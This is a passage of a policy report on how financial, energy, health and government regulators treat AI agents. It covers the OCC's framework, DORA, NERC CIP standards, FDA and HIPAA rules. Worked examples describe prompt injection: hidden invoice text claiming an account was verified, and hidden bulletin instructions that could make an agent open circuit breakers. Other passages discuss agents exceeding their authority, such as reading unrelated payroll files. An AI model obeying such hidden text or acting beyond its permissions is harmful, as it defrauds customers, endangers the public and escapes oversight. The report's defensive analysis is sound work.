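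### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. Its 16 components cover matters such as permitted use, human oversight, suppliers, cyber security and testing.

The OCC suggests classifying an agent by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach depends on what the agent can do, whereas the AI Act uses a list of purposes.

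National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four example tiers. The lowest contains tools that people fully control and that handle no sensitive data. The highest contains critical systems that act partly or wholly on their own and could seriously affect consumers or the bank's finances. Examiners may look more closely at payment agents and at systems that release fraud holds.

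The framework also covers prompt injection and banks' ability to see what agents run by suppliers are doing, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that examiners may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the bank's attack surface, the set of places where an attacker could get in. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that one-off validation is weak when a supplier can change the model or someone can edit its prompts.

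To address agents that exceed their purpose, the OCC suggests writing the limits of an agent's job in testable terms. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that a bank may treat any activity outside those limits as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. An agent that read unrelated payroll files before reaching the right decision on a payment would fail this test, although a comparison with outcomes would count it as a success.

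However, the framework creates no new requirements. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that departing from the framework isn't enough to justify a "matter requiring attention", an examiner's formal demand that a bank fix a serious weakness.

Another recent change may make it harder for examiners to criticise weak controls. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the two agencies told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. Because missing logs are a documentation problem until something goes wrong, an examiner might see that a bank couldn't reconstruct its agent's actions and still lack strong grounds for a formal demand.

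The OCC's framework also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### Supervisors elsewhere

CRA calls international approaches to model and AI risk "increasingly divergent". The table compares the positions of four other authorities: the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA oversees brokers, not banks.

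| Authority and document | Does it name agents? | What it asks for | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, 2026 oversight report | Yes | Firms should consider monitoring agents' access, tracking their actions, restricting their behaviour and deciding where people must be involved | No, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision do |
| MAS, draft guidelines on AI risk, November 2025 | Yes | Board oversight, an inventory of AI uses, an assessment of how much each one matters, and controls from development to monitoring | No, though MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when judging the firm's risk |
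| PRA, model risk principles (SS1/23), in effect since May 2024 | No | A model inventory, risk tiers, independent validation and a responsible senior manager | They are supervisory expectations for banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital |
| APRA, standards on information security (CPS 234) and operational risk (CPS 230) | No | Security controls that match the threats, regular testing, management of important suppliers and prompt reports of serious incidents | Yes |

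None of the four sets a binding duty written for agents. FINRA's report gives the most specific warnings, about agents that act without human approval, go beyond the authority their user intended, or take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. APRA's standards never mention agents, but they would probably have more effect on a bank that ignored those warnings, because APRA can enforce them and they apply to the bank's systems whatever technology those systems use.

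The PRA's definition of a model also covers qualitative outputs, such as a written judgement, so the British principles are easier to apply to an agent than the American ones, whose definition requires a quantitative estimate. Validating an agent is still difficult in practice, and the principles don't directly cover banks that don't use approved internal models. The UK's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has also preferred to apply existing rules to AI rather than write new ones. Those rules include a regime that makes individual senior managers accountable for parts of the business.

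According to Khaleej Times, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank have pressed banks to improve their recovery plans because they fear that advances in AI could disrupt financial markets. Better plans would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, though they may not recover money already sent to a criminal.

### How the EU's DORA applies to agents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It doesn't mention agents, but its rules on information and communication technology (ICT) cover them in four ways.

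1. An agent that a bank runs itself is part of the bank's ICT. The bank must restrict access to what approved activities require, and it must test and approve changes before they take effect.
2. An agent that a supplier hosts is also an ICT service from a third party. The bank must list the contract in a register. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the contract must include rights to inspect the supplier and arrangements for leaving it. The supplier may itself rent the model from another company, so the bank also has to consider subcontractors.
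3. The bank must test systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some firms for penetration tests modelled on real attackers, usually every three years.
4. The bank must report major incidents. DORA defines an ICT incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of its systems and harms its data or services. The first report is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it.

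DORA goes well beyond the US guidance because it is law, and national authorities can penalise breaches. It also covers technology suppliers, which matters because few banks train their own LLMs. European supervisors directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system.

But DORA was written for more predictable technology. A bank can approve changes to its own payment system, but it may not learn that an outside operator has rewritten a tool description. It may find poor security by using its right to inspect the agent's supplier, but it can't use an inspection to predict how the model will respond to a new injection. A penetration tester could also satisfy the rules by attacking passwords and servers without testing the agent with hidden text, so a bank that wants that test will have to ask for it.

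### One payment alert

Suppose a fraud model at a US bank holds a $48,000 payment from a building firm to a supplier's new account. The bank's agent investigates the alert by reading the firm's payment history, its correspondence with the bank and an invoice the firm has uploaded, then writes a case note. In one version of the system, an analyst reads the note and decides what to do. In a faster version, the agent can release the payment itself.

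A criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox sent the invoice. It contains hidden text stating that the bank's compliance team has already verified the new account.

The April guidance applies to the fraud model in this system, provided that the model isn't generative. It excludes the agent that reads the invoice. It also excludes a fixed rule that stops the agent from releasing more than $10,000, because the definition of a model leaves out simple rule-based software. The bank could therefore fully validate its fraud score without anyone examining the agent or the limit.

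Under the OCC's framework, examiners would probably treat the faster version as a higher-consequence use. They might ask what the agent can access, who can suspend it and whether the bank can reconstruct its decision. The version that only writes a note is safer, but the hidden text can still affect what the analyst reads.

Banks are also bound by the Bank Secrecy Act, which may require them to report suspicious activity when an alert concerns possible money laundering. Crowell & Moring warns that errors in closing such alerts may breach the Act. US law also generally forbids a bank to tell the customer that it has filed a report, so an agent that can email customers could cause a breach by disclosing one.

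If the bank were in the EU, DORA would cover the agent, its supplier and any major incident. The AI Act's high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection. In Australia, CPS 230 treats payments as a critical operation, so the bank might have to report a serious failure to APRA within 72 hours.

A careful supervisor would want more than a high overall accuracy rate. If 1,000 alerts a day include 20 real frauds, an agent that clears every alert is right 98% of the time but stops no fraud. The OCC recognises this problem and suggests monitoring rare, harmful events as well as average performance, but it sets no threshold for either.

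These rules leave the bank to decide several important points:

- how often hidden text may get a payment released before the agent is unfit for the job
- whether the $10,000 limit must be enforced outside the model
- how many alerts an analyst can review in an hour before approval becomes a formality
- which changes to the model, its instructions or its tools require new attack tests
- whether to save the full context window
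- how the bank, the agent's supplier and the model's developer will share the loss from a wrong release
- how many small, mistaken releases together make a reportable incident

A bank can settle the second point without waiting for a regulator by setting its payment system not to release any payment above $10,000 without an analyst's approval. Before approving the $48,000 payment, the analyst should call the supplier on a number the bank already has, because the case note may contain the criminal's claim that someone has already checked the account.

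## What rules apply to agents in power, health care and public services?

A hijacked agent at a bank causes mostly financial losses, but in a power station, a hospital or a benefits office, a wrong action can injure people or cut off their income. Most of the binding rules in these sectors are older than LLM agents, but a rule that never mentions AI can still apply to an agent because it covers all software. The table shows whether the main US rule in each sector is silent, applies through general wording or addresses AI expressly.

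| Area | Worst credible result of a wrong action | Main binding rule | Position on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A wide blackout, or injuries near equipment | Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards | Silent on AI, though general duties cover the computers an agent uses |
| Medical treatment | A patient dies from the wrong dose or treatment | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | General rule for software with a medical purpose |
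| Patient data | An outsider obtains or alters a hospital's records | HIPAA Security Rule | General rule that covers "software programs" |
| Public services | Thousands of people lose payments or have their records leaked | Federal information security law and White House memos | General rules for software and AI |

### Computers that control equipment

Operational technology (OT) consists of programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Engineers often describe a plant using the Purdue Model, which runs from sensors and motors (level 0) through controllers and supervisory systems (levels 1 to 3) to business networks (levels 4 and 5).

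CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, uses this model to describe where companies apply AI. Companies typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs in the business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant. CISA lists improving business processes as a use for agents in those networks, but the document doesn't name a utility that runs such an agent.

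Suppose a utility has an agent that reads suppliers' service bulletins and schedules maintenance on transformers. If the agent can only write to the maintenance calendar, instructions hidden in a bulletin might cause a missed repair. If it can also take transformers out of service, hidden instructions could make it open circuit breakers. Opening breakers at several substations during high demand could cause a widespread blackout.

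### Language models near safety functions

In OT, "safety" means preventing equipment from harming people or property, for example by automatically shutting down a turbine to stop it from spinning too fast. The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They worry about reliability, because an LLM can make up a plausible reading, and they also list prompt injection among the risks.

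They are less strict about ordinary control. They advise companies to limit AI's active control when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. An agent could therefore propose a new pump speed for an operator to approve.

The boundary between the two is hard to draw. An agent that postpones the inspection of a pressure-relief valve appears to be making a scheduling decision, but the delay also makes an accident more likely. A company would be wise to treat any change to a protective device, its settings or its maintenance as a safety decision.

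Much of the practical advice in the guide would limit a hijacked agent:

- Send data out of the OT network instead of giving the AI a standing connection into it.
- Set safe operating limits, and return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.
- Log the AI under an identity distinct from those of people and machines.
- Require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products and let the operator switch it off.

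Letting data flow only out of the plant is the strongest of these measures, because an agent with no route in can't open a breaker. But it can still give an operator bad advice. CISA and its partners suggest that staff check AI output against other sensors or their own observations.

Human approval only works for decisions that can wait. Protective relays disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, too quickly for a person to approve each action. Conventional automation already does this job, and an agent should not be able to change the relays' settings.

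The guide is voluntary and covers agents in less detail than its scope suggests. Its two longest examples are about predictive maintenance, where a model warns staff about equipment that may fail, and neither involves an agent that sends commands. The agencies also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly aimed at office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

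### Who may give the grid a command?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk power system, which is mainly large generators and high-voltage lines. In the US, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025) lists the security standards, CIP-002 to CIP-015, and describes them as a minimum framework.

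According to a blog post on Energy Central, these standards don't address AI because almost all of them predate generative AI, but utilities still can't use it wherever they want. A computer comes under the standards if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. That would include a computer running an agent that can open breakers, but probably not one running an agent that only plans next month's maintenance.

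The table gives a simplified account of four standards as they apply to higher-impact systems. The right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Standard | What it presupposes | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel and training (CIP-004) | People with access can undergo training and background checks | Checks on staff reveal nothing about how a model will respond to hidden text |
| Electronic perimeters (CIP-005) | Remote access is either a person's session or communication between systems | An agent connects like a program but chooses its steps more as a person would |
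| Incident reporting (CIP-008) | An incident is a malicious act or a suspicious event | An agent's mistake may be neither |
| Configuration management (CIP-010) | Important changes affect software, network ports or patches | A false note in memory affects none of them |

NERC's operating standards, which are separate from its security standards, are clearer about commands. They define an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, and they require certified staff to run the grid in real time. A utility therefore can't replace the operator with an agent. The definitions don't specify how much of the operator's work an agent may prepare, or whether the operator must check the agent's reasoning before acting on its advice.

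IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, fits agents better. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It calls for systems to identify software processes and devices as well as human users, and to enforce what each may do. It also calls for dividing a plant into zones with controlled connections between them. The maintenance agent is a software process, so these general requirements apply to it.

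Identifying a software process doesn't stop hidden text from steering it, but other requirements in IEC 62443 would limit the damage. Systems must validate inputs that affect the industrial process and, at the highest security level, support dual approval for actions with serious consequences. A utility could require dual approval for opening several breakers at once, whatever security level it is aiming for.

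NERC is modernising its rules, though mostly in response to technologies other than AI agents. In March 2026, federal regulators approved 11 revised CIP standards that allow utilities to use virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several simulated ones (Federal Register, 2026). *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of standards better suited to cloud and third-party services. These could matter a lot for agents, since many rely on a model that another company hosts. In an American Public Power Association article, NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim concedes that the operating environment is changing faster than NERC's standards.

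In the EU, energy companies come under the general duties of NIS2.

### When a medical agent is a device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, while the HIPAA Security Rule protects patient data whatever the software is for. An agent that books appointments has to meet only the HIPAA requirements, but one that treats a hospital's patients may have to meet both.

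UpDoc, a US company, uses agentic AI to follow up with patients between visits, according to MedTech Dive. If an agent of this kind could change insulin doses, a large enough mistake could kill a patient, whether it came from a misunderstood conversation or hidden text in a referral letter.

The law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA extended its policy of not enforcing device rules to more software of this kind. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) reports that the agency still oversees software that replaces clinical judgement or influences time-critical care. An agent that changes a dose on its own would be hard to fit into the exemption because the clinician has no recommendation to review beforehand.

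On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes four levels of activity in the FDA paper, illustrated here with insulin.

| Level in the FDA's paper | What an insulin agent might do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Show that the patient's blood sugar has been high |
| Action-directing | Recommend a higher dose |
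| Action-taking with a clinician's supervision | Prepare a new prescription for approval |
| Fully autonomous | Change the dose itself |

The FDA would combine this scale with a second one, for the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. This approach is sensible because it sorts agents by what they can do to patients. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks whether agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they act autonomously over multiple steps, use external tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review.

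The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices asks about agents but does not regulate them. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents and that some agents may not be devices. Formal policy could take years. The main guidance on AI devices came several years after a similar paper in 2019.

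The FDA is considering a way of testing agents before sale that is loosely based on how doctors qualify. Benchmarks could test whether an agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks safely. The agent would then run in a real clinic without affecting care, which is known as "shadow deployment". This would suit the insulin agent well, because clinicians could compare the doses it would have given with the ones they prescribed.

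The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in the past. For an autonomous insulin agent, monitoring might reveal a fault only after it had harmed patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* reports that the FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. These agents could help find unusual doses, but hidden text might fool them too.

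Existing law addresses attacks on medical devices. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a software bill of materials. Those duties would apply to an insulin agent that is a connected device.

Some developers are staying out of the regulated market until the FDA clarifies its expectations. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive.

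### Patient data and the HIPAA Security Rule

The Security Rule applies to most US health care providers, to health insurers and to companies that handle patient data for them. eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the official online text, requires systems to give access only to "persons or software programs" with access rights. These organisations must also record activity in their systems and verify the identity of whoever seeks access. That section of the rule doesn't mention AI, but a hospital can't claim that its agent is exempt.

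The rule is less clear about whether an agent needs its own identity. It requires a unique name or number for each user, and HIPAA defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, so a hospital might argue that the agent is only a tool and can work under a nurse's account. A separate identity would be much better for security.

The access rule also would not protect other patients' records if hidden text in a referral letter steered an agent that already has access rights to every file.

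Paula Stannard, who directs the civil rights office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), said in April 2026 that the Security Rule should apply to AI as it does to any other technology. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) reports that her office identified data leaks, data poisoning and exposure of patient data to suppliers without the required contract as important risks. Her statement confirms that the general rule covers agents, but it isn't a rule specific to them. Her office also intends to penalise organisations that lack a detailed plan for managing their security risks, so a hospital that leaves an agent out of its plan takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

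HHS proposed a much stricter rule in January 2025. It included the first requirements for assessing the risks of AI (Weber, 2025, *HHS cyber plan for updating HIPAA security rules includes first-time AI requirements*). Organisations would also have to keep an inventory of their technology, update their risk analysis at least once a year and run yearly penetration tests. An inventory would help security staff find agents that a department has installed without telling them. But penetration testers could leave hidden text out of their tests, as they could under DORA.

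HHS now expects to take final action on changes to the HIPAA Security Rule in July 2027, more than a year later than planned, according to *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026). The existing rule stays in force until then.

### US agencies and their own agents

The US military's GenAI.mil platform passed 100,000 deployed agents in two weeks, according to an official quoted in S2i2's *From Frontier Models to Frontline Networks*. The figure is second-hand and doesn't show how many of those agents can change a record or send a message.

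In civilian government, if a benefits agent could both read claimants' letters and stop payments, a mistake or a hidden instruction might harm thousands of people before staff noticed. Agencies also have to defend themselves against other organisations' agents, as the Medicare portal breach in Australia showed.

Federal information security law applies to the benefits agent even though the law isn't about AI. Before an agency starts using a system, a senior official must authorise it and accept the remaining risk, normally after an assessment based on SP 800-53. For cloud services, a programme called FedRAMP provides assessments that agencies can reuse. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), makes each agency head ultimately responsible for the security of software on the agency's network.

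The likely weak point is a change to a system that is already authorised. A team that switches on an agent inside its office software may assume that the existing authorisation covers the agent. A sensible assessor would treat the agent's new access as a change that requires review.

OMB also issued an AI memo in April 2025 that calls for testing before use, human oversight and a way to appeal when AI is the main basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This would cover an agent that stops benefits. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* reports that agencies had 270 days to update their cybersecurity policies and write a policy on generative AI.

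A December 2025 memo requires AI suppliers to provide documents such as model cards, benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, and acceptable use policies, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The listed items don't explicitly include the agent's permissions, its tools or the results of attack tests. An agency that wants these should ask for them in the contract.

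The White House lists nine OMB memos from February to June 2026, and none mentions agents in its title. One, a general rule about cyber threats, covers logging and network visibility, which could be highly relevant to agents.

The Five Eyes guide of May 2026 is voluntary. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, is therefore wrong to claim in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that the guide made knowing what an agent can reach "a named federal security requirement".

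Officials disagree about human oversight of agents. At an October event covered by MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after staff cuts. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges and monitor them continuously, and said he wouldn't give an agent his own access rights.

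Rojas's approach is more realistic for routine work such as sorting documents, if software outside the model enforces the restrictions. It would not justify letting an agent stop someone's benefits without review. David Soto, security chief at the vendor Trellix, told IT Brew that the government should amend existing rules to explain how they apply to agents. For instance, OMB could state that giving an agent a new tool requires a new review of its authorisation.

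### UK departments

UK central government also has general rules that apply to agents. Under GovAssure, departments assess their critical systems against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, and independent reviewers check the results. The Secure by Design policy requires digital projects to manage security risks throughout a service's life. An agent that decides benefit claims would need to meet the same security expectations as the rest of the service.

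Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments must also publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. Claimants could learn from these records that a department uses an agent, but the standard doesn't restrict what the agent can do.

Official procurement guidance includes optional questions about whether a supplier used AI to write its bid or will use it to deliver the service. The buyer learns little about the risk from a truthful "yes". A department buying a benefits agent should also ask which records the agent can change, who can send it text and whether a program outside the model can block a payment decision.
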